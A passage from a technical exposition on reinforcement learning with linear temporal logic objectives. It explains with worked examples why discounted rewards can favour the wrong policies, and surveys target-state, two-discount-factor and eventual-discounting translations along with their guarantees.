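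2. Choose a number of steps t so large that all rewards after step t are together worth at most d/2. This is possible because they add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ).
3. Raise q above 0, but keep it so small that the agent is almost certainly still waiting after t steps. Up to then it has earned the same rewards as an agent that waits forever. Its expected total is therefore at most W + d/2, plus a small amount for the unlikely early exits. For small enough q, the total stays below W + ¾d.
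4. Lower c slightly below 1. The gamble still earns at least c·G, which is above W + ¾d if c is close enough to 1.

The gamble now earns more reward than the patient action, even though the patient action is certain to satisfy F goal and the gamble satisfies it only with probability c.

The argument does not rely on the reward machine having finite memory, so Alur and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards that depend on the entire history. They also note that a small change to the proof covers safety formulas. The argument also covers recurring goals, because an agent that reaches the goal in this environment stays there, and a run therefore satisfies GF goal exactly when it satisfies F goal.

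### How close to one the discount factor has to be

Some numbers show how easily this happens. Let the gamble reach the goal at once with probability 0.9, and let the patient action reach it with probability q at each step, including the first. The agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing else. The gamble is then worth 0.9γ, and the patient action is worth

γq + γ²q(1 − q) + γ³q(1 − q)² + … = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

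At γ = 0.99 the gamble is worth 0.891. The patient action has the higher value only if γ > (1 − q/0.9)/(1 − q).

| q | Average wait | Patient action at γ = 0.99 | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.980 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.497 | 0.99888 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.090 | 0.99989 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million steps | 0.0001 | 0.99999989 |

For each q, some discount factor favors the right policy, but no single one works for every q, because the threshold approaches 1 as q approaches 0. When q is small, 1 − γ has to be below about q/9. If the gamble is more reliable, γ has to be even closer to 1. With a success probability of 0.999, 1 − γ has to be below about q/999, because the difference in discounted reward then has to reflect a failure rate of only one run in a thousand.

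Raising the reward for arrival does not help, since it multiplies both values by the same number. Nor does paying the agent for every step it spends at the goal. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, work out such a case. Their gamble succeeds half the time and is worth γ/(2(1 − γ)). Their patient action spends one step getting to the waiting state and is worth

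γ²q / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in both values and cancels. The patient action has the higher value only if q > (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99.

Safety formulas have the same problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step outside a trap. One action leads into the trap immediately with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever. A second action leads into the trap with probability 0.001 at every step. At γ = 0.99, their expected discounted rewards are 90.1 and 91.0, so an agent maximising discounted reward chooses the second. But the second action satisfies G ¬trap with probability 0, because the agent eventually enters the trap with probability 1, while the first satisfies it with probability 0.9.

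### Why not drop the discount altogether?

With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. This objective is faithful to F goal, but it lacks the property that the usual learning algorithms rely on.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. After each sampled step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. As Chang and Bansal explain, the classical convergence proof needs γ < 1 because each exact update then multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whereas at γ = 1 the largest error may not shrink.

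For example, an agent might start in a state where it can either stay put or take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9. The value V of the start state should satisfy V = max(γV, 0.9γ), and for γ < 1 the only solution is 0.9γ. For γ = 1 the equation becomes V = max(V, 0.9), which holds for every V of at least 0.9. So an estimate that starts too high can stay too high, because the agent always appears able to collect the higher value later.

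Chang and Bansal avoid this by assuming that the agent cannot stay in non-terminal states forever. Under that assumption, they prove that Q-learning without a discount converges to the right values for reachability. Their proof uses the expected time until the run ends in place of the discount factor.

Setting γ = 1 does not give a usable objective when each visit to a recurring goal earns a reward. Every run that satisfies GF goal has an infinite total reward, so a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.01 has the same infinite expected reward as one that satisfies it with probability 1.

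### Paying for each visit

The simplest reward for a recurring goal gives 1 for each visit to the goal, or more generally for each visit to an accepting state of the automaton. According to Alur and colleagues, M. Hasanbeig and co-authors proposed a reward of this type for LTL in 2018. Ernst Moritz Hahn and co-authors later showed that, with a discount factor below 1, a policy that maximizes this reward is not always optimal for the LTL objective.

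In the two-route example, the agent on the slow route visits the goal at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, so this route is worth

1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − γ⁵).

On the fast route the agent is still visiting the goal at step n with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so this route is worth

1 + γ(1 − b) + γ²(1 − b)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − b)).

With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.001, the slow route scores about 20.4 and the fast route about 91.0. An algorithm that maximises this reward always takes the fast route and satisfies GF goal with probability 0. This is worse than the earlier F goal case, where the wrong choice still succeeded 90% of the time.

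The slow route scores higher when 1 − γ⁵ is smaller than 1 − γ(1 − b), which means γ⁵ > γ(1 − b). Dividing by γ and taking the fourth root gives

γ > (1 − b)^(1/4).

The exponent reflects the four extra steps between visits on the slow route. For b = 0.001 the threshold is about 0.99975, and for b = 0.000001 it is about 0.99999975. Read the other way, any fixed γ gives the wrong answer for every break probability between 0 and 1 − γ⁴:

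| γ | Slow route | Fast route (b = 0.001) | Wrong route preferred when b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 91.0 | 0.039 |
| 0.999 | 200.4 | 500.3 | 0.0040 |
| 0.9999 | 2,000.4 | 909.2 | 0.00040 |

As γ approaches 1, the value of the slow route grows without limit. The value of the fast route never exceeds its expected number of visits, 1/b = 1,000, so the slow route eventually overtakes it. The less likely the fast route is to break, the closer γ must be to 1 before this happens.

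### When a higher discount factor makes things worse

A discount factor close enough to 1 works in the two-route example, but an example by Voloshin and colleagues shows that some environments have no such discount factor. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a state with no way out. A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability α, so A is the right choice whenever α < 1.

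With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.8 these are about 50.3 and 80, so the reward favours B. To find the threshold, write 1 − γ² as (1 − γ)(1 + γ). B is worth more exactly when

α > 1 / (1 + γ).

Voloshin and colleagues say that B has the higher discounted reward when α > 1/2, for any γ, but their own formula gives a higher threshold. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, so at α = 0.6 A is worth 1.33 and B only 1.2, and maximizing reward leads to the right action. The threshold falls to 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The correction does not affect their conclusion, because for every discount factor between 0 and 1, B is still worth more than A at some values of α.

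Under the corrected formula, a higher discount factor also makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.5, the wrong policy earns more reward for α between 0.667 and 1, and near γ = 1 it does so for any α between about 0.5 and 1. Short-sightedness is only part of the explanation for what Voloshin and colleagues call "catastrophic myopic behavior". A patient agent that cares only about the average number of visits per step would also choose B, because B averages α visits per step and A only one half.

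Reward per visit therefore has two defects. Discounting gives too little weight to late failures, as on the fast route, though a γ close enough to 1 fixes this in any given environment. The reward also favours policies that visit more often, although GF goal only requires that the visits never stop. Methods that raise γ towards 1 must also change the reward so that frequent visits cannot make up for a lower chance of success.

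### Robustness

Alur and colleagues trace the conflict between discounted reward and LTL to a property called robustness. Two MDPs are η-close if they have the same states, actions, starting state and labels, and each transition probability differs by at most η. An objective is robust if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in an η-close MDP is ε-optimal in the original. A learner with a robust objective can estimate the transition probabilities, find the best policy for its estimate and expect that policy to be nearly optimal in the true MDP.

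Discounted reward is robust. This follows from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. The idea is to run the same policy in two η-close MDPs and to match the random outcomes of the two runs as far as possible. At each step the runs separate with probability at most |S|η/2, so by the kth step they have separated with probability at most k|S|η/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is also the most by which the expected kth reward can differ. The kth reward has weight γᵏ⁻¹, and adding up all steps gives a total difference of at most

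|S|η / (2(1 − γ)²).

This goes to 0 as η does, for every policy. If each policy's value differs by at most D between the two MDPs, a policy that is optimal in one is within 2D of optimal in the other. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 but 100 million at γ = 0.9999. If we rely on this bound, we therefore need much more accurate estimates as γ gets closer to 1.

LTL formulas are generally not robust. In the two-route example, suppose a learner's estimate is right except that it gives one transition in the slow loop a probability η > 0 of leading to the broken state. Under this estimate, however small η is, the agent visits the goal only finitely often on either route, so every policy has satisfaction probability 0 and is optimal. One of these policies always takes the fast route, which in reality is certain to fail, while the slow route is certain to succeed. The error hardly changes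 the slow route's discounted value, which drops from 20.40 to 20.36 when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001.

Michael Littman and co-authors showed in 2017 that even safety formulas lack robustness, and Alur and colleagues prove it with a slightly modified example. The agent starts in a safe state and can stay or leave. In the original MDP, staying is safe forever and leaving leads to a trap. In the η-close version, staying fails with probability η at every step, while leaving reaches a permanently safe state with probability η. The best policy in that version is to leave at once, because an agent that stays forever is certain to fail. In the original, leaving at once satisfies the formula with probability 0, while staying forever satisfies it with probability 1. So no policy that is optimal in the η-close MDP is even roughly optimal in the original.

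Jothimurugan and colleagues give a similar example for reachability, in which a tiny shift in two probabilities changes which of two actions can lead to the goal. Limit-average reward is not robust either, since it can express safety. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) lists average reward, safety and LTL as objectives that are sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

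### Changing the environment as well as the reward

A translation leaves the MDP as it is. Many published methods also change the MDP, for example by forming the product with an automaton. To cover them, Alur and colleagues define a step-wise sampling-based reduction, which constructs a new MDP that a learner can simulate without knowing P. Each state of the new MDP contains a state of the original. When the learner takes an action in the new MDP, the simulator does one of two things:

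- With a probability that does not depend on P, it moves to a new state without consulting the original environment, and the original state stays the same.
- Otherwise it chooses an action in the original environment, observes the next state there and picks a new state that contains it.

The reduction also includes a rule that turns each policy for the new MDP into one for the original. The product is a simple example. Every step in it uses the original environment, and it adds only the automaton's state.

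Another example from the paper converts an MDP whose discount factor varies by state into one with a single factor. Suppose the factor is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in others. The new MDP uses 0.99 everywhere, but at each step in a 0.9 state it ends the run with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or 1/11, by moving to a sink with no rewards. The run continues with probability 10/11, so the expected value of future rewards is still discounted by 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9. The reward on that step is multiplied by 1.1, because the agent now collects it with probability only 10/11. Every policy then has the same value as before.

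For a learner, a reduction must preserve near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, because a PAC algorithm returns only a near-optimal policy. In the earlier example with q = 0.0826 and γ = 0.99, the gamble and the patient action earn almost the same reward, but their satisfaction probabilities differ by 0.1. Alur and colleagues therefore call a reduction robust if for every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that every ε′-optimal policy in the new task is ε-optimal in the original one.

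They prove that no robust step-wise reduction exists from safety formulas to a robust objective, such as discounted reward, provided the new task always has an optimal policy. The proof uses the example with staying and leaving. A reduction does not use the transition probabilities, so it has to treat the original MDP and its η-close version in the same way, and the two resulting tasks are also η-close. Because the new objective is robust, an optimal policy for the altered task is ε′-optimal in the unaltered task if η is small enough. Because the reduction is robust, it maps this policy to one that is ε-optimal in the original MDP. The mapped policy is also optimal in the altered MDP, which is a contradiction because no policy in the example is both ε-optimal in the original MDP and optimal in the altered one.

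The proof covers reductions that take one step in the original environment for each step in the new one, or up to any fixed number of steps. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a reduction with no such limit could be robust.

They also leave open whether a step-wise reduction from LTL to discounted or limit-average reward can preserve optimal policies without being robust. Later papers sometimes cite them for more than they proved. Palasamudram and colleagues, for example, credit them with "ruling out any reduction" from reachability to discounted reward. This conclusion is still correct for step-wise reductions to discounted reward, as the environment with the gamble and the patient action shows.

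We can define a sequence of such environments, for n = 2, 3, 4, ..., in which the gamble succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n and an agent in the waiting state reaches the goal with probability 1/n per step. The patient action is the only optimal choice in each environment. As n grows, the environments approach one in which the gamble always succeeds and a waiting agent never reaches the goal, so the gamble is the only optimal choice there.

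A step-wise reduction would turn all of these into discounted tasks with the same finite set of states, actions and reward. Every such task has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs only a fixed, finite memory (none if the reward depends only on the current transition). There are finitely many such policies, so one of them must be optimal for infinitely many n. Discounted values change continuously with the transition probabilities, so this policy is also optimal in the limit. In the original environment, it would have to correspond to a policy that always takes the patient action and also always takes the gamble, which is impossible.

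This argument does not apply to limit-average reward, whose values can jump when a probability reaches 0. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* provides an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward machines.

### Three different impossibility results

The theorem that infinite-horizon formulas are not PAC-learnable and the results on translations and reductions all concern different things, though they are easy to confuse.

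The theorem on translations applies even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, since an agent that maximises the wrong reward still ends up with the wrong policy. It does not rule out an algorithm that learns to satisfy the formula directly, without any discounted reward. But the PAC theorem covers every learner, whether or not it uses rewards, so such an algorithm cannot have a PAC guarantee.

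LTL translates into limit-average reward, but neither is PAC-learnable, so a translation can exist without a PAC learner. Even if an optimality-preserving translation to discounted reward had existed, it would not have contradicted the PAC theorem. A PAC algorithm would find a near-optimal policy for the reward, but that policy could still be far from optimal for the formula.

A robust reduction would come closer to a PAC guarantee, but it might still not give a PAC algorithm. The accuracy ε′ required in the new task may depend on the transition probabilities, and a learner that does not know them could not work out how accurate it has to be. For this reason, as Alur and colleagues point out, the theorem against robust reductions does not follow from the PAC theorem.

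Finitary formulas avoid all of these obstacles because, as Jothimurugan and colleagues observe, one can always give the reward for success at the same step, when the formula's horizon ends. Every success then receives the same discount, so a quick success is worth no more than a slow one.

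## Translations that become correct as the discount factor approaches one

No single reward and discount factor works in every environment, but a designer can use a family of rewards with an adjustable parameter. For each environment, every parameter value close enough to 1 should give a reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula. Ordinary discounting with a fixed reward per visit does not meet even this weaker requirement, because it can favour frequent visits over lasting ones at every discount factor.

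Two translations become correct as the discount factor approaches one. Both start from the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. In the first, each visit to the goal gives the agent a small chance of moving to a special target state. In the second, rewards are discounted mainly at each visit to the goal and hardly at all between visits.

### A target state that the agent can reach from the goal

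Hahn and colleagues chose Büchi automata because an earlier method based on Rabin automata does not work. Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors proposed that method in 2014. It picks one of the automaton's pairs of sets, rewards visits to the set that should recur and penalises visits to the other.

The counterexample is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner and should settle in either of the two neighbouring cells without entering the fourth. At each step it can rest or move. A move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. Moving once and then resting satisfies the formula with certainty. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two neighbouring cells, so an agent that lands in the other one earns more by moving again, at the risk of entering the forbidden cell. For p = 1/2, the policy with the highest long-run reward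 succeeds with probability 2/3, whichever pair we pick. A Büchi automaton has only one accepting set, so this choice does not arise.

The construction adds one state, the target, to the product. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to the target with probability 1 − ζ, and the original transition takes place with probability ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to maximise its probability of reaching the target. A learner can simulate this without knowing the transition probabilities, since it only tosses a biased coin at each accepting transition.

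For GF goal, we can treat every transition out of a goal state as accepting. In the two-route example with ζ = 0.99, an agent on the slow route has a 1% chance of reaching the target at each of infinitely many visits, so it gets there with probability 1. On the fast route, the probability y of reaching the target satisfies

y = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − b)y, and therefore y = (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − b)).

With b = 0.001 this is about 0.91. The ranking is right, although the fast route's true satisfaction probability is 0.

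The overestimate shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Fix a memoryless policy, and let a be its satisfaction probability and p its probability of reaching the target. A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many chances to reach the target, so p is at least a. A run that violates the formula can also reach the target, but only during its finitely many accepting transitions. If the agent takes f accepting transitions on average before it settles in an end component, this adds at most (1 − ζ)f. So

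a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

On the fast route, f is 1,000. The upper bound is useless at ζ = 0.99. At ζ = 0.9999 it is 0.1, and the actual probability of reaching the target is 0.091.

There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and one of them is optimal. Let δ be the gap between the highest and second-highest satisfaction probabilities among these policies, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ)f_max < δ, no suboptimal policy can reach the target with as high a probability as an optimal one, so maximising the probability of reaching the target also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

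If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, as in the two-route example, every ζ works. This is because such a policy reaches the target with probability 1, while any policy that can violate the formula has some chance of missing the target.

A ranking that is correct in theory may still be hard to learn. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a 41-state model that has two routes. The bad route consists of accepting transitions but ends in a component without any, while the good route has none until it enters a component where they recur. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five runs. At low ζ, the algorithm could not tell the routes apart and mixed them equally, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. With ζ = 0.5 and 20 accepting transitions on the bad route, for example, an agent on that route would miss the target only about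 once in a million runs. Once ζ was high enough, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1.

The same paper reports results on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. In each, the satisfaction probability that the algorithm found matched the one that a model checker computed from the full model. But in 19 of them the best probability is 1, so in theory any ζ would have worked. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when even the best policy can fail.

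### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the product unchanged and vary the discount factor from state to state. Rewards and discounts depend only on whether the product state is accepting:

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
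| Not accepting | 0 | γ |

Here γ_B < γ < 1. The agent multiplies each reward by the discount factors of all the states it has passed through before. If γ were exactly 1, time between visits would cost nothing, and a run with k accepting visits would have the return

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_B^(k−1)) = 1 − γ_B^k.

Infinitely many visits would give a return of 1, however far apart they were. With any fixed number k of visits, the return would approach 0 as γ_B approaches 1, so the expected return would approach the satisfaction probability.

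Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1 so that Q-learning has a unique solution to converge to. This makes waiting slightly costly, and the cost has to vanish faster than the reward per visit. Their condition is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

For example, one can set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)², which gives γ = 0.9999 for γ_B = 0.99. With these values, the slow route in the two-route example is worth

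(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁴) ≈ 0.962,

since four ordinary states separate the visits. The fast route has no ordinary states before it breaks, so its value is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B(1 − b)) ≈ 0.910. This is the same formula as for the target construction, with γ_B in place of ζ.

| ζ and γ_B | γ | Slow route, reaching the target | Slow route, two factors | Fast route, either construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
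| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.738 | 0.991 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.962 | 0.910 |
| 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.091 |

The general proof bounds the value of a policy from both sides. Consider an accepting state to which the agent returns again and again, with n other steps between returns on average. Its value is at least

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ) ≥ 1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ)).

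The condition on the two factors makes the right-hand side approach 1. A satisfying run reaches such a state after a finite average time m, which lowers the expected return by at most a factor of γᵐ, and this factor also approaches 1. Runs that violate the formula enter a component without accepting states after an average time m′, so their expected return is at most 1 − γ_B^m′, which approaches 0. Together, the bounds imply that each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability.

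If the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) stayed fixed at r, a loop with n ordinary steps between visits would have a value approaching 1/(1 + nr) rather than 1. Ordinary discounting has r = 1, which explains the earlier result that a sure visit every second step can lose to a gamble with success probability α whenever α is above roughly 1/2. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the sure loop is worth 0.990, so the gamble is better only if α is above 0.990.

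However, the second discount factor does not help with late failures. In the two-route example, the slow route has the higher value exactly when γ⁴ > 1 − b. This condition does not depend on γ_B, and the threshold for γ is the same as with ordinary discounting, about 0.99975 for b = 0.001.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on two grid worlds, using γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, it has to settle in a safe region and never enter an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned to take a longer path that succeeds with probability 1 instead of the shortest path, which carries a 20% risk. They also measured, over 100 repetitions, how the error in the estimated satisfaction probabilities changed with the number of episodes.

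The other task is recurring. The robot alternates between checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and alerts an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. The paper shows the learned policy for this task but does not measure its error. Neither experiment varied the discount factors.

### From two discount factors to one

Standard algorithms and their guarantees usually assume a single discount factor. Alur and colleagues' conversion to a single factor applies directly here. It replaces heavier discounting in some states with a chance of ending the run. The new task uses γ everywhere, and at each accepting state the agent moves to a sink without rewards with probability 1 − γ_B/γ. Otherwise it receives a reward of (1 − γ_B)γ/γ_B.

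With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, each visit ends the run with probability about 0.0099, the reward rises from 0.01 to 0.0101, and the value of every policy stays the same.

In this form the construction closely resembles the one with a target state. Both end the run with a probability of about 1% at each visit. Hahn and colleagues reward the agent once, when the run ends at the target, while Bozkurt and colleagues give a small reward at every visit and also discount rewards over time.

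### Why nobody can set the parameter in advance

The slow route in the two-route example never fails, so the example is too simple to show the threshold for ζ. Suppose that the first step onto the slow route leads to the broken state with probability 0.2. The slow route then satisfies GF goal with probability 0.8, which is still the best possible, and the fast route satisfies it with probability 0.

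At ζ = 0.99, the agent reaches the target with probability 0.80 on the slow route and 0.91 on the fast one, so it chooses the fast route, which is certain to fail. With two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999, the values are 0.77 for the slow route and 0.91 for the fast one, so the agent makes the same error.

When b is small, the target construction ranks the routes correctly only if 1 − ζ is below about 4b. The threshold for ζ is about 0.996 when b = 0.001 and about 0.999996 when b = 0.000001, and it approaches 1 as b approaches 0. The general condition (1 − ζ)f_max < δ is stricter and requires ζ > 0.9992 when b = 0.001. Applying either condition requires knowing how rare the breaks are.

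A translation with two discount factors can fail even in the original example, where the slow route is certain to succeed. With b = 0.0001, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the fast route has value 0.990 and the slow route only 0.962. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for every environment, the translation is correct when γ is above some threshold below 1. Their proof takes the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, and chooses γ so close to 1 that every policy's value is within half that difference of its satisfaction probability. But both this difference and the speed of convergence depend on the transition probabilities.

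Alur and colleagues identify this dependence as the main drawback of both approaches, and note that users of the target construction choose a large default value. No analysis can remove the dependence from the two-factor construction, because a threshold that worked for all transition probabilities would give a step-wise reduction to discounted reward that always preserves optimal policies, and no such reduction exists.

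Data do not determine the right parameter either. A learner that has seen no break in 1,000 visits on the fast route cannot tell whether b is 0.0001 or 0.0000001, and these values require different parameters. Setting ζ very close to one as a precaution also delays reward. An agent on the slow route receives no reward until it reaches the target, which takes about 500 steps on average at ζ = 0.99 and about 50,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

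### Rewards that arrive sooner

In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) shorten this wait without changing the ranking of policies. Each accepting transition still ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, but it now earns an undiscounted reward of 1 whether or not the run ends there.

Each accepting transition leads to the target with the same probability 1 − ζ, and the agent can enter the target only once. The probability of reaching it is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, or

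p = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

At ζ = 0.99, the slow route in the original two-route example earns 100 on average and the fast route about 91. These are the earlier probabilities multiplied by 100, so the same policies are optimal and the threshold for ζ does not change. The agent now receives its first reward on its first visit instead of after about 100 visits.

One can also remove the target and give a reward of ζⁱ for an accepting transition that follows i earlier ones. The expected total stays the same because ζⁱ is the probability that the run would have lasted that long. Apart from a constant factor, this is the construction of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ = 1, and it is the basis of what Voloshin and colleagues call eventual discounting.

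Daqian Shao and Marta Kwiatkowska proposed a more flexible reward in 2023, which Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, presents again. They add a counter to the product that records the number of accepting visits up to a maximum K. The reward R for a visit may depend on the counter, as long as it does not exceed a bound U, and the discount factor for that visit is 1 − R. Other states have a discount factor γ. If γ is close to 1, the return after several visits is close to

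1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…,

which approaches 1 if the visits continue forever. With K = 0 and a reward of U per visit, this is the construction of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U. A larger K lets the designer pay little for early visits, which may come from a route that soon breaks, and more for later ones.

Shao proves that suitable values of U and γ exist for every finite environment, and also suggests how to choose them. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before the agent enters a component without any. For runs that succeed, let D be the expected number of non-accepting states before the agent settles, and N the expected number of steps between visits after that. According to the thesis, it is enough to set

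U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D).

This rule can fail. In the two-route variant where the slow route succeeds 80% of the time, C is 1,000 on the fast route, N is 5 and D is 0, so the rule gives U = 0.001 and γ = 0.9998. With K = 0 and a reward of U per visit, the slow route is worth 0.445 and the fast route 0.500. The rule omits the gap between the best policy and other policies, which both earlier threshold proofs include.

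The thesis also suggests using the number of states in place of N when N is unknown, but N can be larger than the number of states. For example, in a two-state loop where the agent moves from a waiting state to the goal with probability 0.001 per step, visits to the goal are about 1,000 steps apart.

The experiments compare this method with those of Hahn and colleagues, Bozkurt and colleagues, and Hasanbeig and colleagues on three small environments with random transitions. After training, a model checker computes the exact probability that each learned policy satisfies the objective, and the results are averaged over 100 runs. Some versions of the new method reuse each observed transition to update the estimates for every automaton state, which is possible because the automaton is known.

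On a slippery grid of 64 cells, the versions that reuse data in this way found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. The reuse accounts for much of the improvement, since it performs well even without the counter. In a larger office environment, learning converged in 97 seconds with the counter alone, 70 with the reuse alone, and 28 with both.

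Shao also varied the parameters in an environment with an easy route that passes several accepting states before a dead end. The algorithm learned the optimal policy with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but failed when U was 0.5 or γ was 0.9. Lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did not worsen the result.

### What goes wrong when one factor equals one

Several later papers set γ = 1, which removes the penalty for waiting. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, point out that the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. Learning algorithms find values through this equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For a non-accepting state that the agent can never leave, the equation with γ = 1 is V = V, which any number satisfies.

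In the two-route example the broken state is such a state. Its true value is 0, but suppose an algorithm assigns it some other value c. With γ_B = 0.99, the equation for the fast route becomes

V = 0.01 + 0.99(0.999V + 0.001c).

For c = 0 this gives the correct value, 0.910. For c = 1 it gives 1, the same value as the slow route, and for c = 2 it gives 1.09, so the agent prefers the route that is certain to fail. All three are exact solutions of the Bellman equation, so an algorithm that reaches a wrong one computes zero error and makes no correction.

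Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct values are the only solution if we require a value of 0 in every component where the agent stays forever without visiting an accepting state. They first consider only the accepting states. The factor γ_B applies once between consecutive visits to these states, so errors there shrink. The values of the remaining states then follow from the chances of reaching accepting states. The paper contains no experiments.

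A learner does not know in advance which states belong to such components, but it can set all its initial estimates to 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that this is enough when the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known. Repeated exact updates leave the zeros in these components unchanged, and the other estimates converge to the correct values. Suppose that n′ non-accepting states lie outside these components and that every possible transition has probability at least ε. Then every n′ + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

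1 − (1 − γ_B) ε^n′.

For the slow route alone, n′ is 4 and ε is 1, so with γ_B = 0.99 the error shrinks by at least 1% every five updates. It falls below 0.01 after about 2,300 updates. If the agent left each of the four ordinary states with probability 0.1 per step, the bound would guarantee this only after about 23 million updates, although about 19,000 would be enough. Xuan and Wang report a case study in which the error went to zero and stayed within their bound.

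Learning from samples is harder because the agent also chooses actions and its estimates fluctuate. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) describes the difficulty for the simpler task of reaching a goal once. In its example, as in the earlier one, an agent can stay put or gamble, and an estimate for staying that is too high can remain too high. The gamble here has a value of 1/2.

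Q-learning can make this error even when its estimates start at zero. A few lucky outcomes can temporarily raise the estimate for the gamble to 0.6. Each update to the estimate for staying moves it towards the higher of the two estimates, so it can also rise above 0.5, and no later update can lower it. When the gamble's estimate falls back to 0.5, staying has the higher estimate, and an agent that follows its estimates stays forever and never reaches the goal.

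A γ slightly below 1 makes the solution unique again, but such errors can take a long time to disappear. If the estimate for the broken state starts at 1, with γ = 0.9999 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update lowers it by one part in 100,000, so halving it takes about 69,000 visits to that state.

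## Eventual discounting: counting visits instead of time

With two discount factors, the agent still loses a little value on every step between visits to the goal. Voloshin and colleagues remove this loss with eventual discounting, which applies the discount factor only at accepting states of the automaton.

### The value function

Under eventual discounting, the value of a policy is

V = E[ Γ₀r₀ + Γ₁r₁ + Γ₂r₂ + … ].

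The reward rᵢ is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at step i and 0 otherwise. The weight Γᵢ is γ raised to the number of accepting visits before step i. A run with N accepting visits therefore has the return

(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ),

however long the gaps between the visits are. A run with infinitely many visits has the return 1/(1 − γ).

In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, eventual discounting gives the slow route a value of 100, compared with 20.4 under ordinary discounting. The fast route has no waiting steps before it breaks, so its value is still 1/(1 − γ(1 − b)), or about 91.0. The agent therefore correctly chooses the slow route. Eventual discounting also corrects the example in which ordinary discounting ranks a gamble above a sure visit every second step, because the length of the loop no longer affects the value.

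A reward of γⁱ for a visit that follows i earlier ones is equivalent, as explained earlier, to the construction with a target state when ζ = γ. For every policy,

probability of reaching the target = (1 − γ)V.

For the fast route this is 0.01 × 91.0 = 0.91, the same as before. The two methods rank all policies identically, so they also make the same mistakes.

### How much satisfaction probability the agent can lose

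Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every γ between 0 and 1, and not only in the limit. Let O be the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs that any policy can have. Then the policy with the highest value has a satisfaction probability within

2 · log(1/γ) · O

of the best achievable. The proof compares the scaled value (1 − γ)V with the satisfaction probability p.

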